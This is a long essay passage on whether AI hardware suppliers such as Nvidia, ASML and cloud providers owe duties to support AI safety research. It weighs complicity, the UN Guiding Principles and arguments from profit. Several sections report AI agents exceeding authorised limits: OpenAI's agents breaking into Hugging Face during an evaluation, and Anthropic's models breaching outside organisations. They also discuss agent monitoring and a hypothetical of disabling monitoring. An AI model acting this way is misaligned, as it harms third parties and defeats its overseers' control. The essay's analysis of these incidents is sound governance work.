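# Do AI Hardware Suppliers Have a Responsibility to Support Safety Research?

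## Who supplies AI hardware, and what is asked of them?

AI hardware suppliers are the companies that sell or rent out computing hardware for artificial intelligence (AI). They include chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, which design and sell processors, and compute providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, which rent out processors in their own data centres. They also include the upstream firms that manufacture the chips, memory and factory equipment. The suppliers' best-known customers are developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A leading developer needs tens of thousands of processors working together, and few firms can provide them.

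Safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or loss of control. Whether suppliers ought to support it is a question of business ethics and AI governance. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should have legal obligations and ethical responsibilities connected with the AI that runs on their machines. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, took a narrower view in an October 2026 interview, reported in The Straits Times as *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. He said he would stop supplying a customer that was building unsafe AI, but that there was a limit to how far Nvidia would judge other companies' use of a "general-purpose" technology.

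### From factory equipment to rented computing time

Making advanced AI chips requires machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is its only maker (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes. ASML keeps unusual control over the machines after selling them. In 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML's leadership whether an EUV machine had reached China, where export rules bar the company from selling them. ASML replied with a document that counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 out of service, none of them in China (TechSpot, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, 2026). The company also claimed that it automatically detects any loss of connection and that customers cannot move a machine without its involvement.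 These are ASML's own claims, made during a dispute. Senior US officials did not accept them, but offered no proof that a machine was in China.

Chipmakers also depend on ASML for maintenance. In the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of ASML's sales (€2.76 billion of €9.33 billion) came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had (ASML, 2026). A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would exploit that dependence by ending maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Critics answer that Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart and copy them. ASML knows where its equipment is and what condition it is in, but not what anyone computes on the chips that the equipment helps to make.

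The machines go to factories such as those of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Other firms make the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data, and Nvidia's main source is SK Hynix of South Korea. A contract manufacturer or memory company knows who placed an order and how much it delivered. Unlike ASML, it has no maintenance contract that keeps it involved with its product after delivery, and it may never deal with the company that runs the finished chip. Its leverage, or ability to change the conduct of someone else who causes harm, comes mostly before delivery, when it decides whose orders to fill.

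Nvidia sits between these manufacturers and the data centres in the supply chain. Its graphics processing units (GPUs) began as hardware for video games and remain multi-purpose chips. Once Nvidia has sold them, they belong to the buyer. Nvidia knows who the buyer is, but the buyer may not be the one using the chips. In its accounts, Nvidia attributes only 2.2% of revenue to customers in China. An analyst at the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, whose forecast appears in UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, estimates that Chinese demand accounts for 15 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre business. This estimate includes smuggled chips, data centres that Chinese companies build abroad, and computing time that they rent from foreign data centres. It is one analyst's approximation, and it does not prove that Nvidia was unaware of any of this.

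Nvidia also has limited control over its chips after a sale. Most programs run on them through CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform, and moving work to another company's hardware is slow and costly. This gives Nvidia leverage when a customer wants to order more chips, but much less power over chips the customer already owns.

Some companies, such as Amazon with Trainium and Google with its tensor processing units (TPUs), design chips mainly for their own data centres. Google makes TPUs with Broadcom, a chip design company. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, Google rents out TPUs in its own cloud, sells whole systems to customers such as Anthropic for their own data centres, and sells through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. How much of a customer's use Google can see and stop therefore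 depends on the contract, because rented TPUs stay in Google's data centres while sold ones leave. Google also trains its own AI models, so it is a developer as well as a supplier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its own chips.

The last link is the compute provider, whose relationship with the customer continues for as long as the customer's program runs. Heim and colleagues examined what such a company can observe from its billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. It could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and measure how much compute (computing power) the work uses. It cannot tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the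 customer's code and data. They also consider it an unsolved problem that a customer might disguise one kind of work as another. But a compute provider can cut off a customer in the middle of the work more easily than any firm further up the chain can.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

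### Market shares and revenue

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion a year earlier. Net income was $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue, up from $89 billion. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud and platform companies, spent $60.1 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises spent the remaining $47.5 billion. AMD's whole data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion in the three months to September, and Broadcom's AI chips brought in $16.7 billion in the three months to August.

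These were Nvidia's first results without Huang. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reported that he resigned on 12 November and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. His October comments about refusing customers are now those of a former chief executive.

Market share is harder to pin down than revenue. By Epoch AI's estimates, which Hindustan Times cites, Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chip makers shipped between April and June 2026. Google had 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and China's Huawei 3.2%. To compare unlike chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

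H100 equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. The method relies on specifications, and real performance can differ. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures, and it covers only these five designers.

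Other measures give Nvidia a larger or smaller share. The New York Times has estimated that Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips in big AI projects. DIGITIMES, which counts chips instead of computing power, expects Nvidia's share to fall to 33.1% in 2027, the first time it would be below 40%. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports that JPMorgan put Nvidia's share of agreements for future computing power with leading developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025.

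JPMorgan's number may be the most relevant to the ethics of supply, even though it comes from an investor's report, because it bears on what would happen if Nvidia turned a developer away. A developer with contracts elsewhere could shift some of its work. It probably could not replace everything while chips are scarce, because a rival has to have spare chips to sell.

### Four different requests

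What suppliers owe became a more pressing question in 2026, when developers disclosed that their own systems had acted outside authorised limits. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Some developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then asked for a slower pace. Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, reports that the developers wanted a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, which they said they could not arrange alone, while Huang suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk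 was also a sales pitch. If competing developers cannot each restrain themselves, it is natural to look to the companies that supply them all.

But people want different things from suppliers. One request is that they fund safety research or donate computing time for it, as Nvidia did for British researchers in October 2026. Any profitable supplier could provide such support, even a memory company that doesn't know who uses its products. Such support need not change who receives chips or on what terms.

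Another demand is disclosure, meaning that suppliers tell the public about their products, their customers or the risks they have found. Nvidia used to publish the share of its revenue billed to customers with Singapore addresses. According to JPMorgan's report, that share rose from 8% to 22% in the years after US export controls took effect, and Nvidia stopped publishing it in July 2025. Such a figure costs almost nothing to produce, so objections to publishing it would concern commercial secrecy and customer privacy.

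A supplier could cooperate fully with regulators and still disclose nothing to the public. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to keep records of large-scale use and to verify customers' identities and some of their activities. The identity verification is a know-your-customer check of the kind banks already carry out. A supplier could do all this under strict confidentiality.

Finally, a supplier could refuse to supply a customer, or set conditions, such as testing its models before release. Heim and colleagues call this "enforcement" when a compute provider does it. Huang accepted the principle for chips, though he called the case hypothetical and said a conversation would come first. A chip maker can withhold future shipments, but a compute provider can also cut off computing power the customer is already using.

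An objection to one request may not apply to another. If Nvidia cannot know what its customers intend, that is a serious objection to asking it to refuse dangerous customers, but not to asking it to pay for research. Customer privacy is likewise a reason against some forms of monitoring but not against donations. And a supplier that has donated generously still has not answered a regulator who wants to know where its chips are.

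### Kinds of duty

A company's moral responsibility is what it ought to do or answer for, whether or not the law requires it. An obligation is a more specific duty that someone can state and check. For example, Nvidia might have a responsibility to take safety seriously, and an obligation to give a fixed share of its data-centre revenue to independent safety research each year. An outsider with Nvidia's accounts could check whether it had met that obligation, which would be a legal one only if a law enforced it.

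A supplier's moral responsibilities can differ from its legal ones. Huang cited no law when he said that he would cut off an irresponsible developer, so his answer is most naturally read as accepting a moral responsibility, if a narrow one. Laws can also conflict. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML might have to break Chinese rules to obey American ones. It could not then decide what it ought to do just by checking what the law requires, because the two countries' laws would require different things.

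A duty to avoid contributing to harm also differs from a duty to help. Philosophers often call these negative and positive duties. A shopkeeper who sells a weapon to a man he knows is planning a murder breaches a negative duty. An example of breaching a positive duty is walking past a stranger you could easily pull out of a pond. Many people think negative duties are stricter, but consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, tend to deny that the difference matters in itself.

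The two duties need different evidence. To show that a supplier contributes to harm, a critic has to connect its products to that harm and usually show that the supplier knew or should have known about it. That connection is weaker for the average chip than for a large order from a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds, from figures it calls tentative, that the developers of the most advanced models do not use most of the world's AI compute. However, Nvidia invests in some of those developers as well as selling to them.

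A duty to help depends on whether the supplier can do some good at a reasonable cost, not on any such connection. But then the duty seems to fall on any company with enough money to fund safety research, including banks and oil companies. Anyone who thinks Nvidia owes more than those companies has to explain what makes it different.

The demand to refuse dangerous customers is based mainly on the duty not to contribute to harm. The demand to pay for research seems to be based on a duty to help, unless the payment is meant to make up for risks created by the supplier's own sales. Demands for disclosure and cooperation with regulators could be based on either duty. A supplier can satisfy the duty not to contribute by ending its contribution, but the duty to help has no clear limit until someone specifies how much help is enough.

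## Is a chip maker answerable for what its customers build?

A chip maker does not write its customers' software, choose their training data or decide when they release a model. The usual case for holding it partly answerable for those models is an argument from contribution:

1. The supplier provides something that the harm requires.
2. The supplier knows, or should know, that its customer may cause the harm.
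3. The supplier could act differently at reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who meets these three conditions shares responsibility for the harm.

If all four premises are true, the supplier shares responsibility with its customer. Critics often leave the last premise unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

### Testing the premises

A chip maker supplies something necessary for the harm an advanced model causes, but that alone may not make it answerable. Training such a model also requires electricity and a building, so if supplying something necessary were enough, the local power company would be as answerable as Nvidia.

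*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) distinguishes companies that provide only supporting services, which do not meaningfully affect the outcome, from core players, whose customers depend on them heavily and would struggle to replace them. The paper is about AI that companies assemble from one another's cloud services, not about chips, but in both cases many organisations contribute to an outcome and none controls the whole. Nvidia resembles a core player in that its customers find it slow and expensive to switch. But it has little influence over what a model does, since careful and careless developers can train their models on the same chips.

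The argument for holding a chip maker answerable is more plausible for the dangers of very capable AI than for most everyday misuse. If a hiring model rejects women, the harm comes from its training data and design, and hardly at all from the chips. But if a model is dangerous because it is too capable for its developer to contain, that danger is partly due to the amount of compute that went into it.

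A general awareness of risk is not enough to satisfy the premise about knowledge. A hardware shop that sells thousands of ladders can be fairly sure that burglars will use a few of them. It could question every buyer, yet hardly anyone thinks it shares responsibility for the burglaries. But we do expect explosives sellers to ask questions. A critic of chip makers therefore has to show either that the seller knew something about the particular customer, or that the possible harm is severe enough that even a small chance of it calls for some checking.

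Chip makers often know little about companies further down the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon": a company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. A developer that buys chips from Nvidia is one step away from it, and one that rents them from a cloud company is two steps away. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when several companies' products interact.

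But ignorance is not always an excuse. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, including a technical lead at a company that builds virtual-reality software for defence clients. He seemed relieved that programme managers dealt with the users, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". That arrangement may fairly excuse an individual engineer, but the company that set it up has a weaker excuse, at least if a few questions to the customer would have revealed a problem. Cobbe and colleagues suggest know-your-customer checks as one remedy, though they caution that such measures let a company see only a step or two further along the supply chain.

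A supplier can act differently at reasonable cost without refusing a sale. It can ask for test results, delay a shipment or write conditions into the contract. Even refusal may cost less than it seems. The Straits Times reported that Huang said in October that demand for AI infrastructure would outrun the supply of components for years. If he was right, Nvidia could sell the refused chips to someone else. Nvidia would probably lose more from damage to the relationship, because a developer that fears a refusal has a reason to buy from Google or design its own chips. A rival might also make the sale, which would reduce the benefit of refusing. Checking every buyer would be expensive, but Nvidia could easily afford to check the few largest orders from leading developers.

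In the last premise, "shares responsibility" could mean anything from equal blame to a duty to ask one more question. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that regulators allocate responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while the organisation that uses the AI remains primarily responsible. On this view, one company's responsibility does not reduce another's, so OpenAI would be no less responsible if Nvidia had to answer for a careless sale.

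One reason to want a chip maker to be in some way answerable for what its customers build is that otherwise nobody may be. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains that cross company boundaries among the conditions under which nobody ends up answerable for harm from AI. But wanting someone to be answerable does not show that the supplier deserves blame. We would also need an account of when helping a wrongdoer is itself wrong.

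### When a seller is complicit

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) defines complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. A person is complicit if she contributes voluntarily, knows about the wrongdoing, and knows or should have known that her action contributes to it. She need not want the wrong to happen, so a chip maker could be complicit even if it only wanted to sell chips.

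In their summary of the book (2017), Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from two other kinds of involvement. People who carry out a wrong together are "co-principals", and each is fully responsible for it. Involvement that has no causal effect, such as pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past, is less than complicity.

Complicity also comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin summarise what determines the blame in a formula:

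blameworthiness = function of (badness of the main wrong, responsibility for the contributing act, extent of the contribution, extent of shared purpose)

They intend this as a measure of blame before other considerations, such as any good the act also did. The formula has no weights or units, so it can't settle whether a tiny contribution to a catastrophe is worse than a large contribution to a minor fraud. It still helps in assessing a chip maker's position. The badness could be enormous, but the shared purpose will usually be close to nil, since Nvidia doesn't want its customers' models to escape control.

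The extent of the contribution is the hardest to judge. Lepora and Goodin judge it partly by how close the contribution is to the wrong and whether the contributor can reverse it. A chip maker is further from the harm than a compute provider, which counts in its favour. But a chip maker usually can't take back chips it has sold, whereas a compute provider can cut off a customer whose conduct turns out to be dangerous. This suggests the chip maker should take more of its care before the sale.

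Complicity is difficult to apply to AI because it requires a wrongdoer, and in many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers nobody intends the harm. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and its model still escaped control, there may be no wrong for the supplier to be complicit in. The wrong would normally have to be recklessness, such as running a dangerous experiment without adequate containment. A supplier can be complicit in recklessness only if it knows, or ought to know, something about the developer's precautions, which are much harder to discover than the developer's identity.

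### The United Nations test

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) avoid part of this difficulty because they concern harm to people's rights, intended or not. They apply to companies of every size and sector. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them, but they create no new obligations in international law. They distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm.

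| The company's involvement | What it should do | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide a remedy | A chip maker releases its own AI model, which exposes people's medical records |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its contribution, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help to provide a remedy | A chip maker helps a developer to remove a control that would have stopped an attack |
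| It has not contributed, but its products or business relationships link it directly to the harm | Use its leverage, seek more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship | A developer buys standard chips and trains a model that later harms people |

Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017) explains that a company which contributed to a harm should help to remedy it in proportion to its contribution, while a company with only a direct link to the harm has no such duty. But a directly linked company may still have to end the relationship. Ruggie (2016), who wrote the Principles, said that this "must be an option", particularly when an abuse is severe and the company sees no progress in a reasonable time.

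Ruggie was writing about companies and their suppliers, but the Principles define business relationships broadly enough to include customers, and the official commentary mentions "clients" as a possible source of risk. According to the same passage, a company with too many relationships to examine should start where the risk of harm is most significant. Nvidia would not have to investigate every university and video-game studio that buys its processors, and could begin with the few developers training the most capable models.

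Most chip sales probably create no more than a direct link to harm. The boundary between a direct link and contribution is less clear, because the Principles count omissions as well as actions among a company's activities. A supplier that learns of serious harm, keeps selling and does nothing might become a contributor. This reading is reasonable, but the Principles don't discuss such a case.

The Principles do recognise that ending a relationship is harder when it is "crucial" to the company, for example because it provides an essential product or service with no reasonable alternative source. That fits a chip maker's dependence on TSMC better than its dependence on a large customer, which provides money. Nvidia could argue that losing its biggest buyer would hurt, but this doesn't seem to be the kind of dependence the Principles mean.

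Nvidia endorses the Principles in its human rights policy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The checks the centre quotes from the policy mostly concern Nvidia's suppliers. The centre's index has no question about harm by customers, so it is not evidence that Nvidia does nothing about such harm. Still, a company that endorses the Principles cannot consistently treat harm by its customers as outside its responsibility.

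### The neutrality objection

Asked in his October 2026 interview whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, Huang answered, "It's a hypothetical, but yes." He then qualified this, saying that Nvidia would talk to the customer first, that it doesn't run other people's companies, and that there is a limit to how far it will judge their use of a general-purpose technology.

*Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) summarises a September interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in which Huang was clearer about where responsibility lies. Huang said that developers should not release products they cannot control, and that any developer with no way to contain its experiments should close. He thought a company that sold an unsafe product could face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, and he supported outside safety auditors. He plainly thought that responsibility should fall mainly on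 the company that builds the model.

There are good reasons to hold the developer responsible rather than the chip maker. A developer knows what its model can do, decides how to test it and can stop the work, while a chip maker sees only an order. The chip maker also cannot easily design its chips to prevent dangerous uses, because the same operations train a dangerous model and a model for finding new medicines. And if responsibility is spread too widely, the developer may take less care, expecting someone else to catch its mistakes.

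Another worry is that a company with Nvidia's share of the market would gain something close to a licensing power over AI if it began judging its customers' research. No legislature would have granted that power, and a developer the company refused to supply would have nowhere to appeal.

Engineers make a similar defense. Widder and Nafus found that people who build general tools, far from any final use, were particularly likely to call their technology neutral. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to produce gun barrels. He said he did not know how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun". The interviews show that this view comes easily to people in that position, but they don't show that it is mistaken.

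A better reply is that a general-purpose chip can be sold for a specific purpose. A developer that orders tens of thousands of chips for a new training cluster has a fairly specific use in mind, and the seller may well know roughly what it is.

Nvidia also screens some buyers already. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers who build unsafe AI*, points to its list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI* traces the story to a July Financial Times report, which relied on three anonymous sources and which Reuters could not confirm at the time. More than half of Nvidia's existing customers in the region reportedly failed the first round, though they could reapply. If the report is accurate, Nvidia can turn away many customers when it wants to. But the purpose of the screening was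 to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Checking whether a buyer will resell chips is very different from checking whether a developer's experiments are safe, and SMARTmania notes that nothing so far indicates how Nvidia would recognise unsafe AI.

The outside auditors whom Huang supports could supply the missing judgement. Nvidia could announce that it will withhold large orders from any developer that refuses or fails an independent audit, and apply the rule to all developers. This would still give a private company considerable power, but developers could predict how Nvidia would use it. Huang was answering a hypothetical question and did not promise to do this.

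### Nvidia's other roles

Besides selling chips, Nvidia trains and releases its own AI models and invests in some of the developers that buy its hardware. According to The Next Web, it confirmed in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Nvidia also offers tools for controlling AI agents, including OpenShell, software that limits what an agent may do, and Sentry, a monitoring system that Nvidia claims can isolate a straying agent within milliseconds.

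Nvidia develops models of its own, and it cannot claim to be a neutral seller when those models cause harm. Because it builds models, it also employs people who can understand a safety evaluation, so it could not plausibly claim to lack expertise. But that expertise doesn't give it access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's confidential test results.

When a chip maker invests in a customer, it gains an interest in that customer's success and, depending on the terms, perhaps information or influence. The UN commentary warns that people may see a company as complicit when it benefits from someone else's abuse. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity requires a contribution, so benefiting is not enough. Money that pays for training would be a contribution, in addition to the chips the company supplies. But an investor can want a developer to make a profit without wanting it to cut corners on safety.

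Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face after the attack, so the agreement is not evidence that its earlier sales to OpenAI were careless. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will be answerable for how it hosts and distributes other people's models, but that is a separate matter from selling chips.

The safety tools give Nvidia a commercial interest in one answer to unsafe AI. Huang's remedy was to develop containment and monitoring technology faster. He also told Klein that the compute used for evaluating models could grow tenfold, and Nvidia would presumably sell much of the hardware. This interest is a reason to seek a second opinion on his remedy, though it isn't a sign of bad faith.

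All this makes it hard to describe Nvidia as a disinterested bystander. But the contribution argument requires that Nvidia know what a particular customer will do with a particular order, and none of this shows that it does. Nvidia's investments in some developers also make the worry about power more serious, because they make it a poor judge of those developers' competitors.

### Four sales

Suppose a cloud company buys standard processors from Nvidia, and one of its thousands of customers later uses them to build a tool for fraud. Nvidia's chips contributed to the fraud, but Nvidia knew nothing about it and could not reasonably have found out. On Lepora and Goodin's account, Nvidia is not complicit, and under the UN Principles it has at most a direct link to the harm. Before the sale, its only responsibility was to have a sensible policy on which buyers to examine more closely.

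Suppose a developer's agents break into another company's systems, and the developer publishes a report on the incident and then orders more chips. OpenAI was in roughly this position after August 2026. Nvidia could not have claimed ignorance, because Huang discussed the attack with Klein and attributed it to two engineering problems: containing the agents, and telling them which ways of reaching a goal were off limits. But Nvidia could know about the failure without knowing that it would happen again. The developer may have fixed the problem, and may now be safer than a competitor that has disclosed nothing. If suppliers refused sales after every disclosure, developers would have a reason to hide incidents. Nvidia should ask what has changed and expect evidence. The conversation Huang described would be enough, provided the customer's answers could affect the shipment.

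Custom engineering increases the supplier's contribution. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an essay that applies the book to technology, describes consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The essay counts them as co-principals, like the getaway driver in a bank robbery. A chip maker whose engineers spend months adapting a computing system to one developer's planned model partly resembles those consultants, because the system is no longer general-purpose and the engineers learn a good deal about the plan. But the consultants built a tool for doing wrong, while a training system normally has a legitimate aim. If the developer proved reckless, the chip maker would usually be complicit at most. It would be a co-principal if its engineers had joined in the recklessness, for example by helping to switch off monitoring so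 that training ran faster.

A specific warning increases the supplier's knowledge, even if the chips are standard. The letter Klein asked Huang about, from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, would be too general to count because it described competitive pressure across the industry. But suppose an auditor tells Nvidia that a developer is about to start a training run without working containment, and that the next shipment is for that run. Nvidia would have to check the warning, since a competitor might have invented it, but it could hold the shipment in the meantime. If the warning proved sound and Nvidia delivered the chips anyway, it would meet every condition for complicity in the developer's recklessness. It could not defend itself by saying that the chips have many uses, because it would know about this one. Huang's "yes" seems to commit him to refusing to deliver the chips if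 the conversation with the customer failed.

### From careful selling to paying for research

In each of these cases, the supplier has a duty of care, meaning it must take reasonable precautions against contributing to harm through its sales, but it doesn't have to pay for research. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract about cloud and compute providers, proposes scaling such duties to the severity and likelihood of the harm and to the provider's knowledge, control, means and leverage. By those criteria, a compute provider would usually owe more care than a chip maker, because it can observe and interrupt its customers' work. But the abstract's measures, such as identifying customers, keeping records and restricting access, all concern how a company supplies its service. A chip maker could do everything the contribution argument requires by checking its largest customers, questioning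 them after incidents and holding back shipments after credible warnings, without giving anything to a university laboratory.

A supplier cannot make up for careless selling with donations. According to the UN commentary, a company's good works do not offset a failure to respect human rights. For example, Nvidia's gift of computing time to British researchers would not excuse a reckless sale.

A company that has contributed to a harm owes a remedy to the victims, such as a business whose systems an AI agent broke into. This duty is a weak basis for requiring suppliers to fund safety research, because the research mainly protects people in the future rather than those already harmed. A supplier that had never contributed to any harm would also owe nothing under it.

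A more promising argument starts from the duty of care itself. A chip maker cannot rely on audits if nobody knows how to audit an advanced model. If it has a duty to check its customers, it may also have a duty to help make checking possible, for instance by paying for better tests of whether containment works. This obligation would be fairly small, because it would cover only the research a supplier needs for its own sales decisions, and the supplier could often use tests that someone else had paid for. A general duty to fund safety research would require a further premise, perhaps that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay to reduce the risk that remains after everyone has taken care.

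## Do profit and influence create a duty to pay?

A supplier that sells its products carefully still profits from AI, has money to spare and has influence over the companies that build the models. Any one of these facts might give it a duty to pay for safety research, even though it has done nothing wrong.

### Profiting from a risky activity

The benefit argument goes like this:

1. The development of advanced AI puts people at risk who have not agreed to it.
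2. AI hardware suppliers profit from that development.
3. Those who profit from an activity that puts others at risk should help to pay for making it safer.
4. So AI hardware suppliers should help to pay for safety research.

The third premise appeals to fairness. Suppose a farmer rents out a field for a fireworks display and takes a share of the ticket money. The organisers are competent, and the farmer has done nothing wrong. It still seems fair for him to help pay for a fire crew, because otherwise he shares in the profit while his neighbours bear the risk to their barns.

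But electricity companies, builders and banks also profit from AI. A defender of the argument can say that they owe something too, but that the amount depends on how much of their profit comes from AI. In the quarter to October 2026, data centres brought in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and its net income was 56% of revenue. An electricity company that mostly serves homes and ordinary businesses would owe far less, though one that built a power station for a single AI data centre might owe a good deal. I think this reply works, but it means that chip makers have no special duty and just owe more than most of the many companies that ought to contribute.

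US senators have applied a related principle to electricity. They voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would make data centres needing more than 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The bill still needed House approval. Nobody can estimate the cost of AI risk as confidently as engineers can estimate what a new power line costs and who needs it, so the benefit argument is much more useful for deciding who should pay than how much.

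The economist Milton Friedman would have objected to any such duty. In his 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, he argued that managers work for a company's owners and should make as much money for them as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, a manager who gives company money to a good cause is spending the shareholders' money, or the customers' if prices go up. She is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds without having been elected to do either.

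Some business ethicists reject Friedman's starting point, shareholder primacy, which is the view that managers should put the owners' interests first. An abstract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporations & human rights obligations* dismisses it as a reason to deny that companies have human rights obligations. But a duty to respect people's rights is much narrower than a duty to finance research, so this does little to show that companies must fund research.

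A better reply is that Nvidia's owners might approve safety spending that a manager who looked only at the company's accounts would refuse. Many of them own shares in hundreds of other companies through index funds, and they stand to lose if an AI accident damages those companies. Friedman could hardly object to spending the owners had agreed to, and his complaint about unelected taxation would not apply to a levy passed by a legislature. His objection is strongest against large voluntary gifts that a chief executive chooses alone.

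### Being able to help

Another argument is that suppliers should pay because they can, based on the general duty to help others at a reasonable cost. Nvidia could certainly afford to fund safety research. Its net income averaged about $700 million a day in the October quarter.

This argument is usually modeled on the duty to rescue. *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* (Wood, 2012) lists four conditions for such a duty: the need is urgent, the rescuer has the skill or resources to help, she is in the right place at the right time, and helping requires only a modest sacrifice. Wood borrows Lord Macaulay's example of a surgeon in Calcutta, who need not take a train to Meerut to save someone who is not his patient, even if that person will otherwise die.

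Safety research fits this model badly because it may take years to protect anyone, and the people it protects are mostly unknown. Being well placed to help also matters little when the help is money, because a bank can transfer money as easily as Nvidia can. The argument is more convincing for computing time. When chips are scarce, a laboratory with a grant may still have trouble renting enough of them, and a supplier can move that laboratory to the front of the queue.

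Wood also reports three objections by the philosopher Tom Sorell to treating wealth as the source of a company's duties. A company doesn't need to be rich to meet many of its obligations. The danger to people's rights depends on where a company works and what it does, which may be unrelated to its size. And if duties came from wealth, a huge company that ran into financial trouble would lose them, while a small firm with thin profits could neglect its workers' safety without blame. So Nvidia's wealth may help determine how much it should give, but the duty to give must have some other basis.

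Another objection is that paying for safety research is the government's job. Such research is largely a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid. Governments normally fund public goods through taxes, since they can make everyone pay and voters can hold them to account. The British government's October 2026 budget gave its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, another £120 million, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*. Nvidia already pays taxes and could say it has contributed that way.

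But governments, like companies, are tempted to let someone else pay, since a British discovery about how to contain AI agents would protect Americans too. One response is to pool the money. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the institute's fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This suggests that public and private funding can be combined. And even if governments ought to pay, companies may still owe something while governments pay too little.

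### Using influence

Wood's own argument is about leverage. He thinks that a company can have a responsibility to influence others even when it has contributed nothing to the harm, provided that four conditions hold:

- it has a morally significant connection to the people causing the harm or to those suffering it;
- it can make an appreciable difference, alone or together with others;
- it can do so at an acceptable cost;
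- the threat to human rights is substantial.

The conditions are matters of degree, so the responsibility is stronger when the connection is closer or the threat is more serious. It requires a reasonable effort but does not require success.

John Ruggie, who wrote the UN Guiding Principles, rejected leverage as a basis for responsibility because it would imply that a company ought to do whatever it can. He also feared that rich companies in poor countries would end up doing the work of governments. Wood accepts that "can" does not imply "ought" and relies on the condition about connection to limit the duty. In one of his examples, children sniff glue or solvents to get high, and the companies that make these products have a stronger responsibility to do something about it than companies that don't.

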